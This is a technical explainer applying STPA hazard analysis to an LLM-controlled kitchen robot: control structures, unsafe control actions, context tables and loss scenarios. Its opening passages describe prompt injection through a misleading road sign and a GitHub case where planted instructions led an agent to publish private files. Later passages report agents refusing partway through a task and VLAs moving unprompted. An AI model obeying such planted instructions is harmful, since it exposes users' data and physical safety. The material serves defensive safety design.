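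Only tests can show how often such a path works. In *CHAI* (2025), researchers held up a sign reading "Proceed" in front of a driving system based on a language model, and the system correctly stopped for pedestrians. When they slightly changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, it drove on.

Tool call results are another source of text. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that agents often add each result to the context window, where it can influence all later reasoning. They cite a case on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them. The kitchen robot's tools return brief results such as "arrived" or "grip failed", which leave little room for instructions. But if the maker added a tool for looking up recipes, text from any website could enter the context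 window alongside the resident's request.

An agent with long-term memory could store such an instruction and follow it weeks later. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack studies, of which only 2 concern memory, tool results and similar material. They caution that this count reflects how much attention researchers have paid to the topic, not how large the risk is.

Analysts can treat all these sources the same way, drawing a separate arrow for each one and recording who can write to it and what it may change. For example, anyone who enters the kitchen can write a note on the fridge. The agent may learn about the household's plans from such a note, but the note should not trigger a tool call. Liu and colleagues want software to attach this kind of record to each piece of information. Whether software can enforce those limits on the agent is a separate problem that belongs with the safety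 constraints.

### When controllers disagree

If the operator sees smoke on the camera and turns a ring off while the agent's context window still contains a resident's request to keep her soup warm, the agent will turn the ring back on at its next decision, up to 6 seconds later. If the operator turns it off again, the agent will turn it on again. Each acts sensibly given the information it has, but the design lets both control the hob and has no rule for whose command takes priority.

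Leveson and Thomas describe what designers trade off here. Controllers that act in parallel can respond quickly and independently, but each may make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. A single chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but it is slower and depends on every link. The kitchen robot combines the two, and three rules settle its conflicts:

- Anyone can stop the robot, and a stop overrides any command to move. If the resident or the operator stopped it, only the operator can start it again.
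- When the operator takes over, the skill software rejects the agent's tool calls until she hands back control. The agent receives a message each time, so that its process model includes the change.
- A resident overrules the agent in her own affairs. The operator can halt the robot for a resident's safety, but she can't make it do something to a resident who refuses, such as taking a cup out of her hand.

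Another home might reasonably choose differently, particularly on the third rule. The first rule also has a drawback, because a stationary robot can leave a stove ring burning or a resident without her lunch. The skill software therefore still accepts a command to turn off a ring after the robot has stopped.

These rules belong in the skill software. If they were only in the prompt, the agent would have to judge its own disputes.

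### Where a model update enters

A model update is also a control action, which the developer sends to change the agent's control algorithm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats updates this way in an example where data scientists modify language models that call other software. The researchers checked the modification against a list of ways a control action can go wrong, such as being absent, incorrect or badly timed. Under this approach, a missing update can count as a problem, as can one that makes the model worse.

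If the agent uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to replace the model without any action by the robot maker. The update arrow would then run directly from developer to agent, and the maker could be wrong about which version its robots were using. In the example, the maker keeps its robots on one version and installs a new one only after testing it with the kitchen robot's prompt and tools. The developer can't easily run that test because it knows how the model behaves in general but not what this robot can reach.

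Barrett and colleagues suggest that different control structures apply at different phases of an AI system's life. Separate structures would suit this robot, since feedback on an update may take weeks to reach the developer, while the loop that keeps the arm steady has to run many times a second.

### One model, several levels of command

The kitchen robot's agent chooses ready-made skills. In other designs, a language model writes programs or controls the motors directly, which changes the diagram. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes four positions for the model. It can interpret information for a controller, adjust the settings of a controller that engineers have certified as stable, break a task into steps, or issue the control actions itself. The survey concludes that theoretical guarantees get weaker as the model is tied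 more closely to the fast control loop.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Anthropic, compared several of these arrangements directly. It tested twelve language models from several companies on simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, and on three simulated robots: a four-legged Unitree Go2, a humanoid Unitree G1 and a fixed Franka Panda arm in a kitchen. Some models also controlled a real Go2. A model could command the motors or the gripper at every step, write a program to do so, train a new controller by trial and error, or direct one that was already trained.

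| What the language model does | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the joints at each step | Simulated Go2 | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Writes a control program | Simulated Go2 | Several models balanced it for nearly 2 seconds |
| Commands the joints, or builds a controller for them | Simulated G1 | No model got it to stand up from the floor |
| Moves the gripper at each step | Simulated arm | Success in 0 to 5.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
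| Steers a trained walking controller | Simulated Go2 | Best overall score 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Accepts or changes movements that a VLA proposes | Simulated arm | Much more success than without the VLA, but less than the VLA alone |

These arrangements need different diagrams. When a model commands the joints, it sits directly above the motors and has to respond as fast as they require. When it writes a program, the program controls the motors, and the model's control action is to install or replace the program. A model that trains a controller does part of the robot maker's job.

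Current models are too slow for the first arrangement to work with legged robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing would take about 83 commands a second, while current models without extended reasoning produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They therefore paused the simulation while a model chose its next joint command, so those results show what a much faster model might do. A turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds, so the kitchen agent's 6 seconds is realistic. With extended reasoning, two of the models typically took 15 to 60 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, the kitchen robot would travel 7.5 to 30 metres in that time.

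Feedback also made a large difference. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could place on the gripper's camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, the success rate of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6 to 32 per cent on ten arm tasks. A compass reading improved navigation in every configuration they tested, but extra views such as depth maps mostly had little effect. Testing a language model without its tools and sensors is therefore a poor guide to the controller that an analyst has to draw.

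The runs on the real Go2 were too few to give failure rates, but two of them show how a controller can receive adequate feedback and still act on a false process model. Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin, judged it to be out of the way because it appeared left of a mark in the centre of the image, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and walked the robot towards the door until someone intervened. In both cases, people in the room did the job of the kitchen robot's operator, with a much better view than she would have.

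### A robot with no separate plan

A VLA can appear in the diagram as a controller or as a source of information for the agent. If it replaces the kitchen robot's skill software, the agent sends it an instruction such as "put the plate on the counter", and the VLA commands the motion controller. In the Anthropic experiment, the VLA instead proposed each movement to the language model, which accepted, changed or replaced it.

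It isn't obvious whether the language model or the VLA should have final authority over the robot's actions. On 40 standard tasks, every language model did worse than the VLA did alone, and Claude Mythos Preview failed in some cases because it overrode the VLA too often. But on three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Berman and colleagues ran only 36 trials per model on these new tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

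Either way, the VLA is hard to inspect because it makes no call like `place` that the analyst, or another program, could check before the arm moves. Liu and colleagues point out that it may not explicitly expose its picture of the scene or its plan either. They propose that future VLAs report information such as how uncertain they are or how dangerous they estimate a movement to be. This would help only if the reports matched what the network was doing.

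Analysts can still draw the VLA as a box in the control structure, with its responsibility, instructions, feedback and the movements it commands. In the process model they can list what the VLA must represent accurately, such as the position of a resident's hand, but they can't look inside it to check whether it does. They have to test the VLA's behaviour or put controls on the movements it commands.

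Feedback can also arrive too late when a VLA predicts a series of movements from one image. If each series lasted one second and the VLA was driving the base at full speed, the robot would travel 0.5 metres before a new image could affect its path, more than twice its stopping distance of 0.225 metres. The safety controller could still prevent a collision because it has its own sensors. But neither it nor the motion controller could detect that the VLA was pouring water towards a socket, because neither has a record of where the sockets are.

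## Unsafe control actions: when a command becomes dangerous

In the third step of STPA, analysts go through the commands in the control structure and ask when each one would lead to a hazard. The kitchen robot's `set_hob` command can warm a resident's soup or set fire to a tea towel, depending on what is on the ring.

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action (UCA) as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. They distinguish four types:

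1. The controller does not provide a command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller provides a command that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller provides a command that could have been safe, but does so too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. An aircraft's computer may apply the brakes for as long as it sends the brake command, so it can start braking on time and still stop braking too soon. If the designers instead give it separate commands to start and stop braking, neither has a duration, and the same mistake becomes a "stop braking" command that comes too early. Analysts should find the dangerous behaviour either way.

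Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. This is plausible because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But early uses of STPA left out commands that last too long. These were added in 2011, after Thomas developed a more systematic procedure that revealed cases analysts had missed. Even with a complete set of types, analysts can still overlook a relevant detail, such as the towel.

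### How to write one

A UCA has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and a link to the hazards. The towel example looks like this:

| Source | Type | Command | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | provides | `set_hob` (on) | when a towel is lying on the ring | [H-2] |

The context is essential because a command that was always dangerous would not belong in the design. The context can include the surroundings, the robot's state, earlier actions, or a value within the command, such as the heat setting.

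An unsafe control action should state the context that makes the command dangerous, as in "The agent provides `set_hob` (on) when a towel is lying on the ring [H-2]." If an analyst writes "The agent turns on the hob, causing a fire," that gives the result but not the context, so a programmer can't tell when the robot should leave the hob off. Adding "because it thinks the towel is a pan" gives only a possible cause, which belongs in step 4. The command is dangerous whatever the agent takes the towel to be.

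Words such as "too early" need the same care. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a visiting spacecraft "too early", which he rewrites as capturing it while its thrusters are still on. Engineers can design a check for running thrusters. In the kitchen, "hands over the tea too early" could become "hands over the tea while it is hotter than a set temperature", though someone would still have to determine that temperature.

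A UCA doesn't have to cause a hazard every time, and analysts should list it even if a safeguard would probably catch it. If someone steps in front of the robot and the agent doesn't send `stop`, the safety controller will normally intervene. The missing command is still a UCA, because the safeguard might fail and nobody would design an agent to rely on it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the same four types of UCA to the most capable AI models, likewise leaves causes and existing protections until later in the analysis.

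### The kitchen robot's table

The table below covers three of the seven tool calls. The source is the AI agent throughout.

| Command | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `set_hob` | Does not turn a ring off when the pan has gone from it [H-2.1] | Turns a ring on when a towel is lying on it [H-2]; sets a high heat when the pan contains oil [H-2] | Turns a ring on before putting the pan on it [H-2.1] | Not applicable |
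| `hand_over` | Does not give a resident her walking stick when she is standing without it [H-3] | Gives a full cup of hot tea to a resident whose hands are shaking [H-2.2] | Holds out a cup before the resident has stopped walking towards it [H-1] | Releases hot tea before the resident has gripped the cup [H-2.2]; keeps hold of the cup after she has started to pull it away [H-2.2] |
| `stop` | Does not stop when a person steps into the robot's path [H-1] | Stops the arm while it is pouring from a kettle [H-2.2]; stops where the camera faces an open bathroom door [H-4] | Stops only when a person is already closer than the stopping distance [H-1] | Moves off while someone is still bending down in front of it [H-1]; stays still while holding a meal that a resident has to eat with her medication [H-3] |

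The last column applies only to commands that have a duration. A ring keeps its heat setting until another `set_hob` changes it, so that command has none. A ring that stays on too long appears in the table as a missing or late command to turn it off. `hand_over` does have a duration, because in this example the arm holds out the object until the agent ends the call and the gripper opens. The designers might do better to let the skill software, which measures grip force, decide when to open the gripper. The UCA would remain on the list, but its source would be the skill software instead of the agent.

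Stopping can go wrong in the six ways shown in the table, though engineers often treat it as the safe option. If the robot stops with a kettle tilted, the water keeps flowing. The safety controller could cause the same problem by stopping the robot when a resident comes close during pouring, so it needs its own row in a full analysis. The bathroom door is a hazard because the remote operator receives the camera images and is not entitled to watch a resident undress.

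For commands that include a value, Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to consider whether the value could be too low, too high or in the wrong direction. Too high a heat under a pan of oil could start a fire. Chicken left undercooked by too low a heat could make a resident ill, but H-2 covers only fire, toxic gas, electric shock and scalding. A UCA with no matching hazard usually means that the list of hazards is incomplete, so the team could add contaminated food to H-2.

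Seven tool calls and four UCA types make 28 cells for the agent. Each cell may contain several UCAs or none. The operator can send the same seven calls, which adds another 28 cells, and the other controllers have their own commands. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* also found several UCAs for each control action and calls this typical. The work can be tedious, which is one reason researchers have tried using language models to draft the lists, as in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*.

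### Why robots can't rely on refusing bad requests

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, that robots need safeguards that take account of the situation. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the researchers say that work on alignment, which means training AI systems to act in line with human values, has focused almost entirely on chatbots. A chatbot can usually treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever asks, but a robot has to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room.

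George Pappas, the article's senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Barez (2026), a co-author of the article, expands on this example in *AI robots can go rogue*, pointing out that the tilt of the kettle, the flow of the water and the path of the arm are the same in both cases. A filter that checks only the movement therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can one that checks only the wording of the request, since the resident asked for tea both times.

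Context can also include what is happening in the building. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that a robot may need to drive differently along the same hallway when the hallway is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency.

Barez exaggerates the difference between chatbots and robots by calling chatbot safety "absolute". A chatbot's answer about a medicine dose can be right for one person and dangerous for another. But a chatbot can answer most questions safely without knowing who is asking, whereas a robot needs to know something about its surroundings to make almost any movement safely.

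The definition of a UCA already includes context. STPA analysts list dangerous contexts in advance, while Robey and colleagues also want the robot to reason about context as it acts. According to Penn Engineering, their proposal combines explicit rules in the prompt, safety checks at several stages, and training on data that includes information about safety.

The two approaches can work together. A list of UCAs defines what the rules and checks should detect, and a model that reasons about its surroundings may recognise a danger that nobody listed. But this second protection depends on the model's judgement, and Barez thinks, in an opinion piece, that today's models struggle badly with such judgements about the physical world. The robot dog that walked into a bin in Anthropic's experiment is one example that fits his view.

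### A context table for the hob

A context table makes the search for dangerous contexts more systematic than relying on someone to think of them. Analysts choose the conditions that matter, list every combination, and decide whether the command would lead to a hazard in each.

Three yes-or-no conditions are a reasonable start for switching on a ring: whether there is a pan on it, whether there is anything flammable on it, and whether someone is attending, meaning that a person in the kitchen is able to turn the ring off.

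| Pan on the ring? | Flammable thing on the ring? | Someone attending? | Is it safe to switch on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No [H-2] |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No [H-2] |
| Yes | Yes | No | No [H-2] |
| No | No | Yes | No [H-2.1] |
| No | No | No | No [H-2.1] |
| No | Yes | Yes | No [H-2, H-2.1] |
| No | Yes | No | No [H-2, H-2.1] |

Only one of the eight rows is safe. Analysts who started with accidents would probably have found the towel on an empty ring, but they might have missed the second row, where everything looks normal except that nobody is there to notice if the pan boils dry. If another home allowed the robot to attend the pan by itself, the analysis would also need a UCA for `go_to`, because the robot would leave the ring unattended if it drove away.

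The table also helps check the control structure, because the agent's process model must include all three conditions and the agent needs feedback about each.

The safe row can still be hazardous if the pan is empty, because H-2.1 covers a ring with nothing cooking on it. The analysts should therefore add a fourth condition, whether there is food or liquid in the pan. This doubles the table to 16 rows, only one of which is safe.

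### How the tables grow

The number of rows is the product of the number of values each condition can have. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and adding a heat setting with five levels brings the total to 5,120, which is too many to review carefully by hand.

Thomas developed a formal version of STPA that lets software do much of this work. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, he lists applications to a radiation therapy machine, adaptive cruise control, flight procedures over oceans and a Japanese cargo spacecraft.

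He writes each UCA as a combination of the controller, the command, whether the controller provides it, and the context. A context consists of one value for each condition. Software can generate every combination, and engineers then remove the ones that don't lead to a hazard. They also consider whether the command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late in each context. When a train has stopped in an emergency, for example, opening the doors is right but opening them late is hazardous.

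The software can then turn the results into requirements. For one command in a context c, let HP(c) mean that providing the command leads to a hazard, and HNP(c) that not providing it leads to a hazard. R(c) means that the controller has to provide the command. The requirements must satisfy two rules:

if HP(c), then not R(c)

if HNP(c), then R(c)

HP is true in seven rows of the hob table, so the robot must not switch the ring on in any of them. If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no requirement can satisfy both rules, and the software can flag the conflict. Suppose a resident has to eat a meal with her medication, the food has to be cooked, and nobody is free to attend the pan. Switching on the ring leads to H-2, but leaving it off leads to H-3. Thomas prefers to resolve such conflicts by changing the design so that neither hazard occurs. Here, the home could keep a ready-to-eat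 meal in the fridge.

He found real conflicts of this kind when he analysed a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power plant. His table had four conditions and 16 rows, and in seven of those rows closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he reported that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered those seven situations. This is good evidence that a table can draw attention to neglected cases, though it doesn't show how many a different method would have found.

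If analysts consider only hazards, a robot that never switches on the hob may meet every requirement. Thomas therefore adds the contexts in which a command is needed for the system to do its job. The software can then also detect conflicts between doing the job and avoiding a hazard.

He has several ways to keep the tables manageable:

- **Combining rows.** If there is no pan on the ring, the other two conditions in the hob table don't affect the answer. One row can replace four. In a train-door example with four conditions, Thomas reduced 16 rows to six.
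- **Using broader conditions.** For the train doors, he used "emergency" to cover fire, smoke and toxic gas, because all three require an evacuation.
- **Writing rules.** An engineer can write a rule such as "switching on a ring with something flammable on it leads to H-2", and the software applies it to every matching row. Thomas reports filling tables with hundreds of rows from only a few rules.

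The values for each condition still have to cover every possibility. Thomas notes that "open" and "closed" leave out a partly open door. In the kitchen, "pan on the ring" and "no pan on the ring" leave out a pan that is half on the ring and about to tip over.

Software can fill in and check a table, but it can't detect a missing condition. The three-condition table would pass every formal check even though it omits the empty pan. In the *STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson writes that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, because there is no mathematical model of the whole system and how it will operate. Nobody can prove a list of conditions complete either, for the same reason.

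### "Tidy the counter"

STPA is harder to apply to AI agents when a command has no fixed meaning. If a resident says "tidy the counter", the agent has to decide which things belong there and where to put the rest. In a similar example from Barez, "clean up a spill in the kitchen", the robot interprets the particular room and invents a plan instead of matching the request to a prepared list.

Writing the UCA as "The resident provides 'tidy the counter' when her lunchtime tablets are laid out on it [H-3]" would require a separate UCA for everything that might be on a counter. It would also make the resident responsible for checking, when the design is not supposed to rely on her.

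It is more practical to analyse the tool calls that the request leads to, because the agent can make only seven kinds of call, however it interprets "tidy". One UCA for `place` could be "The agent puts an object that a resident needs somewhere she can't reach [H-3]." This covers her tablets, her glasses and objects the analysts have never seen.

The broad wording keeps the list of UCAs short, but it leaves the agent with the hardest judgement, which is using its process model to decide which objects a resident needs. Three tablets on a paper napkin, for example, look much like rubbish.

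Another remedy is to check commands before the robot acts on them. According to *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), most planners based on language models generate a plan for any command, even an unsafe or defective one. The paper presents SafeGate, a checker that combines a neural network with explicit rules and draws on the safety standards ISO 12100 and ISO 13482. It reports that SafeGate reduced the acceptance of unsafe and defective commands.

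But an advance check can't account for later changes. The counter may be clear of medicine when the robot starts, and a carer may put the tablets there a minute later. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that checking a system in advance is not enough when tasks and surroundings are open-ended. It proposes separate modules that monitor the robot and intervene while it works. Such a monitor could protect the tablets if it recognised them, which brings back the problem of knowing what matters to a resident.

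### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a resident asks the robot to pour bleach into the mop bucket, and later asks it to add vinegar to remove limescale. Each request is a normal cleaning job, but bleach and vinegar together produce toxic gas (H-2.4). Andrew Hundt, who co-authored the study of chatbots and harmful tasks described earlier, told Lindahl (2025) that there can be many steps between a robot's actions and their consequences.

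Listing dangerous sequences of commands is impractical, because seven tool calls can form 7⁵ = 16,807 different sequences of five calls, even before considering which objects they involve. Analysts can usually avoid this by including the result of earlier actions in the UCA's context, as in "The agent provides `pour` with vinegar when the bucket contains bleach [H-2.4]." This UCA applies regardless of how many steps ago the bleach was added, or whether the robot or a cleaner added it.

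*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) defines safety in a similar way for AI agents that write programs to control a robot arm. It uses s for the state of the surroundings at step t, and U for the set of unsafe outcomes:

a run is unsafe if sₜ is in U for at least one step t

A run can be unsafe even if every command in it looks harmless. A run that was dangerous at any point is also unsafe, even if it ends well. For example, if the robot holds a kettle over a child's hand and spills some water, the run is unsafe even if the robot then fills the mug correctly.

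The definition can identify a bad run, but not which command should have been different. The robot could have refused to pour the vinegar or emptied the bucket after using the bleach, so analysts need to consider both pouring the vinegar and failing to empty the bucket as UCAs. They also have to know that bleach and vinegar react, and the agent has to know what is in the bucket. A camera may not distinguish bleach from water, and an earlier tool call may no longer be in the agent's context window.

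### When the agent refuses halfway

A refusal can be a UCA too. Suppose a resident asks the robot to move a walking frame that is blocking the fridge. The agent picks it up and drives off, then notices another resident's name on the frame. It decides it shouldn't move the frame without the owner's permission and declines to continue. This is a reasonable answer to the request, but it leaves the robot holding the frame in the middle of the kitchen, out of the owner's reach.

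If an agent picks up a walking frame and then refuses the rest of the task, it also withholds the command that would return the frame to its owner. The four-type scheme classifies this as a command not provided: "The agent does not put a walking frame within its owner's reach after picking it up [H-3]." Stopping partway can therefore be more dangerous for an agent commanding a robot than for a chatbot, which usually leaves only an unfinished answer.

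*When Coding Agents Get Arms* expects an agent to stop before it reaches an unsafe state, either by declining or by explaining the risk and waiting for the user to confirm. This is sensible if nothing gets worse after the agent stops, but waiting for a reply can be dangerous when a pan of oil is on a lit burner. A run in the study also ends when the agent uses up its allowed steps. If that happened while the oil was heating, the robot could leave it on the burner without having refused anything.

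One remedy is for the agent to consider the whole task before it starts. For example, it could have checked the frame for a name before picking it up. This is worth doing, but some reasons to stop appear only later, such as a resident falling while the robot is cooking.

For each task, designers can also specify a state in which it is safe to stop and the steps needed to reach it. The agent could still refuse to continue, but it would first have to turn off the ring, put down the kettle or return the frame.

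In some cases, reversing the action is also dangerous. A resident may now be standing where the frame was, so returning it could knock her over, while keeping it would leave its owner stranded. Thomas's tables can identify this kind of conflict, and the remote operator may need to resolve it. Hundt calls refusing or redirecting harmful commands essential and says that robots can't yet do it reliably. Tests of how often a model refuses are therefore useful, but they also need to record when it refuses.

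### Movements without names

A VLA has no list of commands for the analyst to go through. If it moves the arm ten times a second, a 30-second pour takes 300 small movements, almost all of which would be harmless alone.

For some hazards, analysts can treat the whole stream as one continuous command and ask whether its speed, force or direction could be wrong. An example is "The VLA moves the arm towards a person faster than it can stop before contact [H-1]." This works well for collisions but not for Barez's kettle, because the same movement can fill a mug or scald a hand.

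For hazards like that one, analysts can look for events within the stream that change something in the kitchen, such as the gripper opening or a kettle tilting far enough for water to flow, and treat each event as a command: "The VLA tilts a kettle of hot water past its pouring angle when there is no container under the spout [H-2.2]." The fourth type also applies, because the VLA could start pouring correctly and continue after the mug is full.

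This approach misses events that nobody chose to include. For example, the arm might snag the handle of a pan on its way to the cupboard, without gripping, pouring or putting down anything. A program that checks for the kettle UCA also needs data on what is in the kettle and what is under the spout, which the arm's joint angles don't provide.

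## Loss scenarios: why an unsafe command is given, or a safe one goes wrong

In the fourth step of STPA, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe control action. The kitchen robot's agent should not switch on a ring with a towel on it, but designers can't do much to prevent this until they know how it could happen. A better prompt won't help if the towel is out of the camera's view, and a better camera won't help if the agent switches the ring on with the towel in plain view.

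Analysts write each explanation as a loss scenario. Leveson and Thomas distinguish scenarios that lead to an unsafe control action from those in which a safe command does not take proper effect, for example because it never reached the motors. When an AI agent gives the commands, analysts can easily overlook the second type, such as a robot that keeps driving after the agent has told it to stop, and look only for reasons why the model would choose badly.

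### Four places to look

In the older procedure, analysts work from a drawing of the control loop marked with possible causes, such as delayed feedback or a failed component, and decide for themselves how to word the scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds to a complaint that the procedure for finding UCAs works well but writing scenarios feels ad hoc. He sorts scenarios into four classes and gives each class a fixed form. The Handbook already covers all four classes, so the scheme mainly changes the wording and the order of the work.

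For the UCA "The AI agent provides `set_hob` (on) when a towel is lying on the ring [H-2]", the four scenarios are:

| Where the fault lies | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller | The agent provides `set_hob` (on) when a towel is lying on the ring. The camera image it receives correctly shows the towel. |
| Feedback | A towel is lying on the ring. The images and other information that the agent receives do not adequately show this. |
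| Command path | The agent does not provide `set_hob` (on) when a towel is lying on the ring. The hob receives the command anyway. |
| Controlled process | The hob does not receive `set_hob` (on) when a towel is lying on the ring. The ring heats up anyway. |

Each row isolates one part of the loop by fixing its input and output. In the controller row, the input is an image of a towel and the output is a command to heat the ring, and the analyst has to explain how one led to the other. For the command path and the hob, Thomas inverts the UCA and assumes that the agent did the right thing, so those two rows would stay in the analysis even if the language model never made a mistake.

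None of the rows contains a cause yet. Thomas wants analysts to consider solutions while the scenarios are still broad, and then to refine the scenarios by adding causes. For each scenario, they have to look for causes in which something fails and causes in which everything works as specified. A quick way to find them is to ask the engineers who know that part of the system. In one of his examples, this took under 15 minutes per scenario class.

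His worked example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensor he simplifies to one that reports a touchdown when it detects enough vibration. If a working sensor reports a touchdown while the lander is still in the air, it must have detected enough vibration. The analyst can then ask the engineers what could shake the legs during the descent, such as the legs unfolding or the jolt of the parachute.

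In the controller scenario for the lander, the touchdown input correctly shows the lander in the air, but the software shuts down the engines anyway. The review board thinks something close to this happened at 40 metres, when the software acted on its old touchdown record. Thomas notes that the real software had no requirement to keep the engines running unless there was an active landing signal. The accident fits two classes because it had two causes at different heights. An analyst who stopped after finding the false signal could have missed that the software had stored it.

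Thomas, who developed the scheme, reports that it revealed overlooked scenarios in every project that used it, including projects on aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. He lists as drawbacks that it has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out.

### Why the agent would heat a towel it can see

Thomas refines the controller scenario by dividing the controller into several parts and asking how each could explain the decision. For the kitchen robot's agent, this gives the following causes.

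| Part of the agent | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | The prompt makes the agent responsible for having soup ready at noon, but not for checking that the hob is clear |
| Control algorithm | The agent treats the towel as something the resident will move before the ring gets hot |
| Process model | The agent takes the towel to be on the next ring |
| Updating of the process model | The agent relies on an earlier image of a clear ring, although the latest one shows the towel |
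| Current mode | The program around the model has shortened a long conversation and cut out the instruction about flammable things |
| Other inputs | A resident says that the hob is clear, and the agent gives this more weight than the image |

Thomas warns that finding a false process model is usually not enough, because designers need to know why it is false before they can correct it. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial version of the slides, suggests checking process model updates in much the same way as control actions. A controller may fail to update its process model, update it incorrectly, update it too late, or stop updating it too soon. It may also start from a default value that is wrong. An agent that assumes a ring is clear until an image shows otherwise has a dangerous default, because it will switch on a ring it has never looked at.

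The resident's remark is a cause only because another input conflicts with the image. The controller scenario assumes only that one input is correct. Thomas ends this scenario when the remark reaches the agent. The reason for the remark belongs under feedback. For example, the resident may have cleared the hob herself before a neighbour put the towel there.

### Why the towel would not show

For the feedback scenario, an analyst can reason as Thomas does about the leg sensor, and ask how a towel could still be on the ring if the camera works and the image shows no towel.

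The towel could be under a pan with only a corner sticking out at the back, or it could be white on a white hob. Steam could cloud the lens, or the robot's own arm could block the view. The program might also shrink each image to save time, reducing the towel to a few pale dots. In all of these cases, the camera meets its specification. A cracked lens or a loose cable is also possible, but a maintenance check would probably find those.

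An agent can also give an unsafe command because its information is out of date. If it receives an image of the kitchen at the start of a decision and sends its command 6 seconds later, a resident could put down a towel in that time. The command could then be unsafe even though the agent judged the image correctly.

The most serious cause is that nothing in the design requires the robot to be looking at the hob, or even to be near it, when the agent calls `set_hob`. The skill software sends the heat setting directly to the hob, so the agent could heat a ring from the far side of the kitchen with no current image of it. Thomas includes feedback missing from the design among the common causes. An analyst who considered only what can go wrong with a camera would be unlikely to find this one.

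### Why the ring would heat without the agent

A delay on the command path can make a safe command dangerous. Suppose the agent sends `set_hob` (on) while the ring is clear, but the hob's wireless connection drops. The skill software keeps trying to deliver the command, which gets through 40 seconds later, after a resident has laid a towel on the ring. Thomas gives delayed and stored commands as examples from real projects.

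The command could also go to the wrong ring. The agent might ask for the clear ring on the left, while the skill software numbers the rings from the other side. Or the command could come from another controller, the remote operator, who can send the same tool call but has a worse view of the hob.

In the remaining scenario, the ring is hot even though the hob received no command. A switch could have stuck, which is an ordinary failure, or the robot could have turned a knob with its elbow while reaching for a cupboard. Most likely, though, someone has just finished cooking. A ring stays hot after the hob switches it off, possibly hot enough to scorch a towel, while the hob correctly reports a heat setting of zero. The agent's process model therefore also needs the ring's temperature, which the hob in the example doesn't report.

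### A stop that does not stop the robot

The same scheme works for commands that a controller should give. One of the UCAs in the previous step was "The agent does not provide `stop` when a person steps into the robot's path [H-1]". Thomas inverts this for the command path and the controlled process, so that the agent does what it should:

- Command path: The agent provides `stop` when a person steps into the robot's path. The motors do not receive it.
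- Controlled process: The motors receive the stop command. The robot does not stop in time.

The skill software could cause the command-path scenario by running tool calls one at a time, because `stop` would not run until the movement it was meant to interrupt had finished. A programmer would have good reason to run calls this way, since `pick` should not start until `go_to` has finished.

Two of the kitchen robot's rules for settling disputes also conflict. One rule lets anyone stop the robot, and the other has the skill software reject the agent's tool calls while the operator is in control. Suppose the operator is driving the robot and the agent notices a resident coming from the side. The agent sends `stop`, but the skill software rejects it because `stop` is a tool call. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the second needs an exception for `stop`. An analyst could have noticed this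 while drawing the control structure, but is more likely to notice it when asked how a correct stop command could fail to arrive.

Neither problem would affect the safety controller, which acts directly on the motors. A wet floor would affect it, however. The robot's stopping distance of 0.225 metres assumes that the base brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If spilled water halves this, the distance becomes

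d = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres

The agent, the operator and the safety controller can each stop the robot, but all three depend on the same wheels, so having three controllers gives no protection against this cause.

If a VLA replaced the skill software, the agent's stop command could also fail inside the VLA. Webtekno's *Yapay Zekâ Destekli Robotlar "Hiçbir Şey Yapmadan" Duramıyor* reports on tests of six VLAs in simulation. All six moved when given no instruction, and five performed tasks that nobody had requested. Adding text that told the models to keep still when they had no instruction did not work for any of them. Further training stopped the models from performing tasks in response to unsuitable input but did not guarantee that they stayed still. A safeguard between the model's output and the robot worked better, preventing unrequested movement in five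 of the six.

These tests give designers reason to doubt that a VLA will stop when they withdraw its instruction or send it the word "stop". The tests are weak evidence of how often a real robot would move by itself.

### What an analyst can know about a language model

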